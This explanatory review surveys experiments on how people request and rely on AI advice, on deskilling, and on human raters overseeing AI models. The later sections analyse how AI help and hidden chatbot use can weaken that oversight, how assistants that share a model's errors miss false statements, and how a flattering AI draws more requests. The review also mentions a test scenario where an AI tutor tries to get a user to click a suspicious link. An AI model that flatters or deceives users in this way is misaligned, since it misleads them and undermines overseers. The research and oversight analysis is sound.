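Overall, people who had the button requested a second opinion on only about one review in six. Requests were slightly more common when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

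People who could request second opinions, whether or not they did, rejected more of the AI's right answers than the control group did. They did not accept detectably fewer of its wrong answers, and their accuracy was about the same. The results look better for people who asked. Lu and colleagues took the 31 people who had requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them to similar people in the control group. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject detectably more of its right ones. They were right on 73% of reviews, compared with 69% for their matches, but that difference could be due to chance.

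The matching accounted for characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test, but not for how much people doubted the AI to begin with. People who ask for a second opinion may be more sceptical than people of the same age and education who wouldn't ask. If so, they would have rejected more wrong answers anyway. Also, if the button didn't make the people who used it reject more right answers, the increase in rejected right answers across the whole group must have come from people who never pressed it. Perhaps the offer made them suspicious of the AI, or perhaps one of the two results is due to chance.

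Opinions from workers who usually disagreed with the AI were less useful. People who requested them accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the level of disagreement, but these workers must also have been poor judges. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and they agreed with it on about 6. At best, they were right on those 6 and on the 5 that the AI got wrong, for a total of about 11 out of 20. That is about 55%, barely better than guessing.

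Requesting a check therefore seems to differ from requesting an answer, because people who want a check are more willing to reject the AI's answer. In the face experiment, this led them to give fewer right answers, since the AI was seldom wrong and the score gave them little useful information. With the film reviews, the AI was wrong more often and some of the second opinions were good, so the extra scepticism did less harm and may have helped.

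Asking an AI for more information sometimes has a similar effect to asking for its answer. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papenkordt in which people who asked for explanations followed the AI more. They rejected fewer of its right answers but accepted no fewer of its wrong ones. A written explanation gives reasons to believe the AI, so it may reassure a doctor without helping them check the dose.

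The checks in these experiments were also much weaker than those available in a hospital. A drug guide doesn't depend on the chatbot and is usually more reliable than the chatbot or a colleague's memory. Doctors who consulted it whenever they doubted a suggested dose could reject wrong doses without rejecting many right ones, but they would still miss wrong doses that looked plausible.

### Advice that appears only on disagreement

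Kokje and colleagues also tested a setup in which people don't choose when to see advice. In their third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without AI and 40 with its answer always visible. For another 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The table shows their final mistakes per 100 pairs.

| | Advice always shown | Advice only on disagreement |
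|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 1.9 |
| All mistakes | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Both kinds of advice led to fewer mistakes than working without AI, and the difference in mistakes between the two kinds could be due to chance. When advice appeared only on disagreement, people switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time if the AI was right and they were wrong, but only 16% of the time if the AI was wrong and they were right. Per 100 pairs, this advice corrected about 5.8 mistakes and caused 0.9.

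When advice appears only on disagreement, people get no warning if they make the same mistake as the AI, as with other triggers. This happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. People gave the AI's wrong answer on 2.8 of every 100 pairs, compared with 2.1 when its answer was always visible. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to the shared mistakes, and find that advice on disagreement does better once they exclude those mistakes. But they exclude them from only one side of the comparison. People who always see the AI's answer must also sometimes reach the same wrong answer by themselves, and those mistakes are still counted. The shared mistakes therefore don't fully explain why people did worse on these pairs.

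Under this arrangement, a doctor would enter a dose and see the software's advice only if it recommended a different one. This would catch some of the mistakes people make when they feel confident, which opt-in advice misses. It would also interrupt people less than constant advice, since they and the AI disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs. The experiment didn't include a group that could ask for advice, so it can't show whether disagreement is a better trigger for advice than people's own doubts.

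### When advice on every case does little harm

People don't always follow wrong advice when an AI offers it every time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified everyday things, such as boats and bears, in 256 distorted photographs. The AI's suggestions appeared beside three quarters of the photographs, in darker green the more confident the AI was. The AI was less accurate than people working alone for some participants, about as accurate for others, and more accurate for the rest.

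People did better with any of these AIs than without one. Their accuracy was close to what they would have achieved by always choosing the better of their own answer and the AI's. Even people with the weakest AI improved, so they must have rejected many of its mistakes. There was no opt-in group, but letting people request advice with a button could hardly have made them much more accurate.

The AI was less accurate on the photographs where people reported low confidence. This is consistent with the view that people who choose when to ask will tend to consult the AI when it is more likely to be wrong. Yet people did far better on these photographs than they would have by copying the AI. The pattern is hard to interpret because people rated their confidence after seeing the AI's suggestions, and a pale display indicating the AI's uncertainty may have made them less confident.

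Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why people did so well: they were already good at recognising everyday things, they had to state their confidence in every answer, and they learned the right answer after each photograph. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered, though feedback made no difference in one of the delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues. Seeing the AI's uncertainty may also have helped, since it warned people about some of the suggestions most likely to be wrong. A hospital could show doctors how confident the software is and ask them how sure they are of each dose, but quick feedback would be harder to arrange.

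## Does asking stay selective with repeated use?

A doctor who asks a chatbot about one patient in ten this month may ask about six in ten next year. Most experiments on opt-in advice end within a single session, so they can't show whether people keep deciding case by case whether to ask. After many good answers, the doctor may start asking out of habit. The doctor may also mistake the chatbot's knowledge for their own, or lose the skill needed to recognise a wrong dose.

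### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In Lee and Moray's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave partly to automatic controllers. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and took over when the opposite was true.

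Suppose a doctor thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and feels 95% sure of the doses of common antibiotics but only 60% sure of rare ones. This rule predicts that the doctor will ask only about the rare ones. If a run of good answers raises their estimate of the chatbot to 97%, the rule predicts that they will ask about both. Their asking is then no longer selective, even though their own knowledge hasn't changed.

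The rule also predicts that a doctor who became more confident in their own knowledge would ask less, and might not ask about doses they would get wrong. Routine asking and inflated self-confidence therefore have opposite effects on the number of requests. Neither change is a mistake if the doctor's estimates are accurate. If the chatbot is right 97% of the time, asking about common antibiotics may be sensible.

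### Do people ask more over time?

The clearest record of the same people's requests over several months comes from an experiment with chess students. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the 12-week study, which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran with over 200 students. The training software gave everyone tips at key moments, and one randomly chosen group could also press a button for help at any time.

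Students with the button asked for help about 5 times per game in the first week and about 11 times by week 12. In a 40-move game, that is a rise from one move in eight to more than one in four, so they were still choosing when to ask, but much less selectively. Their performance improved by 30% over the programme, compared with 64% for students without the button. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games.

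Harder opponents may explain part of the rise. Poulidis writes in *Research platform overview* that the platform used adaptive games, which may have raised the difficulty as students improved or won more games with help. The software's moves were also much better than the students' own, so asking was a good way to win even though it was a poor way to learn.

The chess students wanted to learn and knew that asking so often was bad for their learning, but they pressed the button anyway. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 40% of those with the button said they would choose no tips at all in future training. Their behavior is a problem for the view that choice protects people. *Investment and Self control*, an economic model of researchers who can delegate work to an AI, finds that having the option can't leave researchers worse off over time if they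 have no self-control problem, because they would decline help that did them more harm than good.

A much shorter experiment suggests how a habit might begin. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 592 people to start differently, some doing two small tasks with a chatbot and others doing them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with the option of using the chatbot. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

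People had little to gain from using the chatbot on easy tasks. In a separate experiment by Yu and colleagues, these tasks took an average of 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it. Yet people who had just used the chatbot were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so experience made their judgement worse. The team measured people's choices immediately after they used the chatbot, so the effect on those choices may not last until the next day. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it could be simple inertia.

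In at least one longer study, people stayed selective about when to consult AI, although they often asked it about simple problems too. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at one academic institute three times over about six months. By the last survey, 95.7% used AI daily. They reported consulting it for 74% of difficult problems, 57% of simple ones and 48% of complex ones, and use had risen most for the difficult problems. These figures are self-reported, and the percentages are all consistent with a group of only 23 people.

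How an AI behaves also affects whether people want to return to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to a group without AI. The gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. This effect appeared early and persisted. Feeling understood explained much of it, but feeling more certain did not. A chatbot could therefore get more requests for advice without giving better answers.

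### Do people check less over time?

People could keep asking selectively and still become less careful with the answers. In the event-planning experiments, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often used AI in daily life were no more likely to request its advice, but relied on it more when they received it. This doesn't prove that regular use caused the difference, because frequent users may have been more trusting from the start. Still, a hospital could see a steady number of requests while its staff accepted more wrong answers.

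In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds and could watch the relevant part, ask an AI or do both. Over the rounds, 15% more participants went straight to the AI for short videos and 17% more for long ones. But when a misleading AI replaced a helpful one, the share who asked and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Some people noticed the change and became more careful, but most did not check, even though the video was in front of them.

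Programmers also seem to change how they check an AI's work as they gain experience with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a report by the AI company Anthropic, covers Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code. When Anthropic collected the data, the default settings required users to approve each action. *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of that report, says that new users let the tool act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped routinely approving actions and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the figures don't show how any one person changed.

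Having users approve each step may not have been much of a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests, and suggests that people can start approving out of habit. But most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many bad ones people missed.

### Self-assessment after using AI

If a chatbot's answers made the doctor overrate their own knowledge, the doctor would be less likely to ask or check when they should. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Before and after, participants estimated how many problems they, the AI and the two together would get right.

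| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| AI alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

The score for people without AI comes from an earlier study of 3,543 people. People with ChatGPT scored about 3.5 problems higher than that group but overestimated their own scores by about the same amount. A second experiment with 452 people offered payment for accurate self-assessment and found the same pattern.

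The first row shows no sign that AI makes people overconfident in themselves, although these results are often taken to mean that. After the task, people expected to do as well without AI as they had expected before it. Their estimate of the AI's score rose, even though the AI got fewer than 14 problems right. The spread of answers is so wide that some participants must have entered impossible scores above 20 for the AI. However, the estimate also rose by more than a point in the two performance groups whose answers show no sign of this.

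By Lee and Moray's rule, these people would want to ask the AI more often. Before the task, they thought it would beat them by 4.9 problems. Afterwards, they put the gap at 6.1, when it was really about 4.2. They would also have had less reason to check, because they thought they had only 3 or 4 wrong answers when they had 7. Their confidence in each answer was a weak guide to which ones were wrong, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

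A larger experiment also found no clear evidence that using AI makes people worse at judging their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without AI and predicted their score on a final test. Those who practised alone underestimated their score by 0.93 questions, and those who practised with ordinary AI help by 0.53. The five groups did not differ significantly. Inflated confidence in one's own ability is therefore the least well supported of the three worries, at least after a single period of use. Nobody has shown what happens after longer use, such as a year in which a doctor rarely works out a dose alone.

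### Losing the skill to check, or never gaining it

A doctor who still doubts the chatbot needs enough knowledge to recognise a wrong dose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people build such knowledge with AI help. They gave 52 experienced programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could explain Trio or write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

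The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% gap, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without the chatbot learned this skill by making more errors and fixing them. The chatbot did not make people significantly faster overall.

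How people used the chatbot seems to have affected their quiz scores. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code. The researchers sorted them into three groups, each of which averaged under 40%. Another 12 asked about concepts or asked for explanations of the code, and their groups averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the second 12 may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Four of the low scorers stopped being selective in less than an hour. They began by asking one or two questions and ended by having the chatbot write everything.

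Heavy use was also the problem in other studies. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let people request AI help with logic puzzles. Heavy users later did worse than comparable people, while light users did about as well as similar people who used no AI. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) found that AI help made people give up sooner and do worse when they had to work without it.

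The longest study followed over 26,000 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. AI users did just as well in exams as their classmates if they spent as long on homework. Students decided when to start using AI, so some of the fall in exam scores could reflect other changes in their lives. But if the two-year delay is real, an experiment lasting an hour, or even 12 weeks, could miss most of the harm.

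Experts who already have a skill may be at less risk of losing it. The best-known evidence that they can still lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on.

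| | Examinations | Found at least one precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and focused without it. That seems more plausible than a loss of skill, since the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and the study covered only about three months after the AI was introduced. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once they knew they had to search without it.

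AI may not have caused the whole fall in detection. Detection was lower afterwards even when doctors used the AI, although trials generally find that such software raises it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors' weaker unaided performance could have made AI look more useful in those trials. But the centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered detection with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against assuming that AI alone caused the change. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, associates AI-assisted colonoscopy with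 learning rather than a loss of skill, and describes that study's results as reassuring.

The Polish doctors did not choose when to use the AI, so the study can't show how opt-in advice affects skill. A doctor who asks about one patient in ten gets far more unaided practice than one who sees a suggestion every time. That advantage shrinks as the doctor asks more often, and it may be smallest for rare drugs if the doctor always asks about those.

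### Learning from experience, and better AI

Repeated use can also make people better at choosing. The quiz teams learned which topics their AI teammates handled badly, and some people in the video study began checking when the AI misled them. Among the Chinese students, the estimated loss in exam scores shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, and it also shrank among those who had started early. Students and teachers seem to have adapted, though not fully. In all of these cases, people could find out that they or the AI had been wrong, while a doctor who never learns what happened to a patient has much less to learn from.

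Asking more often also makes sense if the AI improves. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about 30 of 100 patients, the chatbot is wrong about 10% of those, and the doctor accepts half of its wrong answers, or 1.5 errors. Two years later, the doctor asks about 90 patients, and a better chatbot is wrong about only 2%. If the doctor still catches half of the wrong answers, the doctor accepts 0.9 errors, and the chatbot can correct more of the doctor's own mistakes. If the doctor has stopped checking and accepts 90% of the wrong answers, that number rises to 1.6. Total errors could still be lower than before, but the doctor would have lost much of the benefit of the better chatbot.

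Greater accuracy also makes it harder to learn where a chatbot fails. In this example, the chatbot gives fewer than two wrong answers per 100 patients, and the doctor may not notice them.

### The missing long-term evidence

No study described here has followed professionals for a year or more while recording when they ask an AI for advice, whether its answers are right and whether they check them. The chess study recorded requests for 12 weeks, but the software was almost never wrong. The student study lasted long enough to detect slow changes, but students reported their own AI use. The colonoscopy study measured real clinical work, but the doctors could not choose when the AI was on.

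Studies of chatbots used for company are longer than most, but they don't measure whether people stay selective about when they ask. In the experiment behind *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), people assigned to use AI socially for five weeks felt more attached to it but did not report becoming more dependent. The researchers followed up a year later to look for predictors of problematic use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, heavier use could be a result of their problems as well as a cause.

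A hospital could fill much of this gap by recording every prescription, including those written without opening the chatbot, and having pharmacists check a random sample for errors by doctors and the chatbot. It would also need to switch the chatbot off on randomly chosen days, while keeping the drug guide and pharmacists available, to measure how well doctors prescribe without it. Comparing their prescribing on those days in the first and twelfth months, alongside that of doctors who never had the chatbot, would show whether the chatbot's users were losing the ability to catch its mistakes.

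## When people who oversee AI can ask another AI for help

The doctor's chatbot learned partly from other people's judgements. Developers pay people, called raters, to compare a model's answers, check its facts and look for misbehaviour. The developers use the ratings to train the model and to decide whether it is safe to release. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts as part of OpenAI's work to improve its models.

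As models take on harder work, raters find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, so developers want to give raters AI help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes, for example, showing raters a model-written critique. It also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

The selection argument also applies to raters who can choose when to ask for help. A rater who asks only when they cannot judge an answer alone gets help on the cases where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. A rater who accepts a wrong dose can also do more harm than a doctor who accepts it for one patient, because the rater may help teach a chatbot to give that dose to many doctors.

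### From a request to a recorded rating

Suppose a rater has to compare two answers about an antibiotic dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Answer A gives the full dose and answer B a reduced one. The rater doesn't know which is right and asks an AI assistant, which wrongly says that A is correct and gives a fluent reason. The rater has a few minutes per comparison, finds nothing wrong with the reason and chooses A.

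The developer's database now records that a person preferred A. Unless somebody designed it to, it doesn't record that the rater was unsure or that the preference came from an AI. The developer uses many such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the rating is part of a safety test instead, the chatbot gets credit for a dangerous answer.

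The rater might have chosen A without help, so the assistant didn't necessarily make this rating worse. But it can make different raters' mistakes more alike. Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer and take a majority vote, which works because people make different mistakes. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five see the same wrong advice and each has a 40% chance of resisting it, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one rater.

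### What kind of help fact-checkers need

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several kinds of help for online workers judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about the claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

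The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, meaning its verdict matched that of trained fact-checkers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving the raters those sentences and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

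This arrangement sends raters the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. If the same AI helps them, it will be wrong about 40% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested whether its help could still be useful by giving nine groups of raters different parts of its output and a tenth group no help.

Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotes, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% with help, 61.5% without).

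Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, answering correctly 86% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about half those of raters without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotes alone probably did less harm because raters had to draw their own conclusions, and the AI may have found good evidence even when it misread that evidence.

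Another group of raters saw two arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. The arguments neither misled nor helped them. These raters had twice as much to read as any other group, and may have ignored the arguments.

In a further experiment, the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who had seen the quotes, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. Practice clearly mattered later, when the researchers returned to the same pool of workers and found that individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Quotes no longer made a detectable difference on the 280 hard ones, and raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence than when they had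 no help.

Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but wrong verdicts that came with reasons still misled them badly. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, by contrast, people rejected far more wrong answers when they had both rewards and immediate feedback. Feedback may therefore have mattered more than the rewards, although the tasks differed and many raters may have thought the 80% target was out of reach.

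### Help across many kinds of task

Overseeing AI involves more than fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 online workers answered the same questions.

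The researchers left out one source that was too easy for the AI and tested their methods on 952 of the remaining questions. The AI got 68.9% right, while people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. Sending people the questions on which the AI's confidence was low raised overall accuracy to only 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The rules they tried achieved almost none of that gain. Some also used people's confidence in their own answers, which hardly helped.

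Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was especially low. The AI got only 46 of these right. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For the other group, the AI split each question into smaller ones, called subtasks. People in this group answered the subtasks the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined all the subtask answers into a final answer. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

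| Help | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

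Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and people did accept a lot of wrong advice. But the advice did not lower their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, because they had answered four fifths of those questions wrong without it. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test, under which people overrely only if wrong advice makes them do worse than they would alone. By that test, these results show no overreliance, but people still caught few of the AI mistakes that an overseer is supposed to catch.

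### Why subtasks worked differently

Subtasks didn't produce the same gap between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because they answered the subtasks without seeing its answers. But they also describe a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer to every subtask, so this explanation is doubtful.

The way the AI split the questions explains at least part of the difference. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a suspicious link. People were supposed to judge whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious, but the AI that split the questions produced ten subtasks about matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about the tutor's behaviour. All 17 deception questions ended with a wrong final answer.

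The AI alone had answered 14 of those 17 questions correctly, and those 14 made up almost a third of the 46 questions in the table's middle column. The subtask method was right on about half of the other 32. Its low score therefore comes largely from losing the original question and is not evidence that people were more careful.

Splitting worked better when a question consisted of separate facts that people could look up. On 20 such questions, the majority answer with subtasks was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the majority answer with subtasks was right only once, while people without help got six right. Both sets of questions are small, but the pattern makes sense. A rater could check separately whether a drug leaves the body through the kidneys and how well a patient's kidneys work, but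 to judge the whole treatment plan, they would have to weigh such facts together.

### Who decides when help appears

Raters in these two studies did not choose when to get help. The researchers used the AI's confidence to pick the cases, then showed help on every one. Jain and colleagues let raters open menus for more detail, but the main help was already on the screen. When the task was split into subtasks, people had to answer the ones the AI was unsure about and could choose whether to comment on the rest.

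This resembles system-triggered advice, but the trigger was the AI's low confidence in its own answer rather than a prediction that the person was wrong. It fails when the AI is confidently wrong. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater's own doubt might be a better reason to look again at those cases. In the tutoring conversations, people caught attempts to extract personal information that the AI missed, and the AI caught suspicious links that people missed.

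Neither study can show whether raters would ask for help at the right moments if they had a button for it. The face-matching and film-review experiments let people choose when to ask, but they were not judging the output of a model in training.

Raters who like AI might ask it for help most often and check its answers least. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with less favourable attitudes to AI corrected more of its wrong labels and were more accurate overall. Participants in that study saw the AI's labels without asking. If they had to press a button to see them, those with less favourable attitudes might seldom do so, and most requests could come from the people worst at catching the AI's mistakes.

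### Help that nobody records

Some raters already choose when to consult an AI, without telling anyone. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for doing this. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. Neither report shows how often raters do this.

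Surveys of online workers give a rough idea of how often people use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones, and recorded when they copied and pasted text. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of workers on the platform Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk either admitted using a chatbot or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. Nobody on Prolific admitted using one. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, since about 41% of those workers had closely related internet addresses.

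The rate could be higher or lower for rating work. The method also works only when people paste text, so it would miss a rater who reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and then clicks "answer A". When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used a chatbot, and many others gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

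Researchers often can't tell which answers to discard. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, 58 of them to evaluate model output. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and six of those 44 said they had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

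Unrecorded use also makes experiments on AI help harder to interpret. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues told participants that they could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. So some people in the group without help may have asked a chatbot, which would make the help provided in the experiment look less useful than it was.

Hidden chatbot use is a particular problem when a developer combines human and AI ratings. If a rater has copied a chatbot's verdict, the developer counts an AI's opinion as a person's and mistakes agreement between the two ratings for confirmation. Firing raters who use chatbots may discourage this, but it also gives other raters a reason to hide it. A developer could instead offer an approved assistant, save each rater's first verdict before any help appears, and record what the rater asked and whether the verdict changed. Raters might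 still use other chatbots, but the developer could at least see how the approved one affected the ratings.

### When the assistant shares the model's blind spots

Even a complete record can't protect a developer if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model it is helping to judge. The clearest case is a model that helps produce the answers it is graded against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers label the themes in 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers then graded GPT-4's labels against the workers' majority choices.

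On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, and only the human labels used as the answer key changed. The task was subjective, so some of the suggestions may have improved the key. But a developer who saw only the second score couldn't tell how much of it came from GPT-4's influence on the people grading it.

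Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate models or share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Even a different type of AI may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors.

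A less accurate assistant can therefore be better for oversight. Suppose a model makes 100 statements, 10 of which are false, and a rater doubts all 10. One assistant judges 80% of statements correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, so it would approve about 2 of the 10 false statements. Another assistant is 94% accurate, but it learned the same falsehoods as the model, so its 6 errors are all approvals of false statements. The first assistant would also wrongly reject about 18 true statements, which would waste the rater's time and could spoil other ratings, but it would catch about 8 of the model's mistakes, while the second would catch 4.

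Training can reinforce errors that raters and their AI assistant both miss. When they approve a false statement, training rewards the model for it and makes the model more likely to repeat it. The errors they catch become rarer, so those that remain are increasingly ones the assistant misses. Before giving raters an assistant, a developer could test it on false statements that the model has made and that experts have checked without AI, and count how many it approves.
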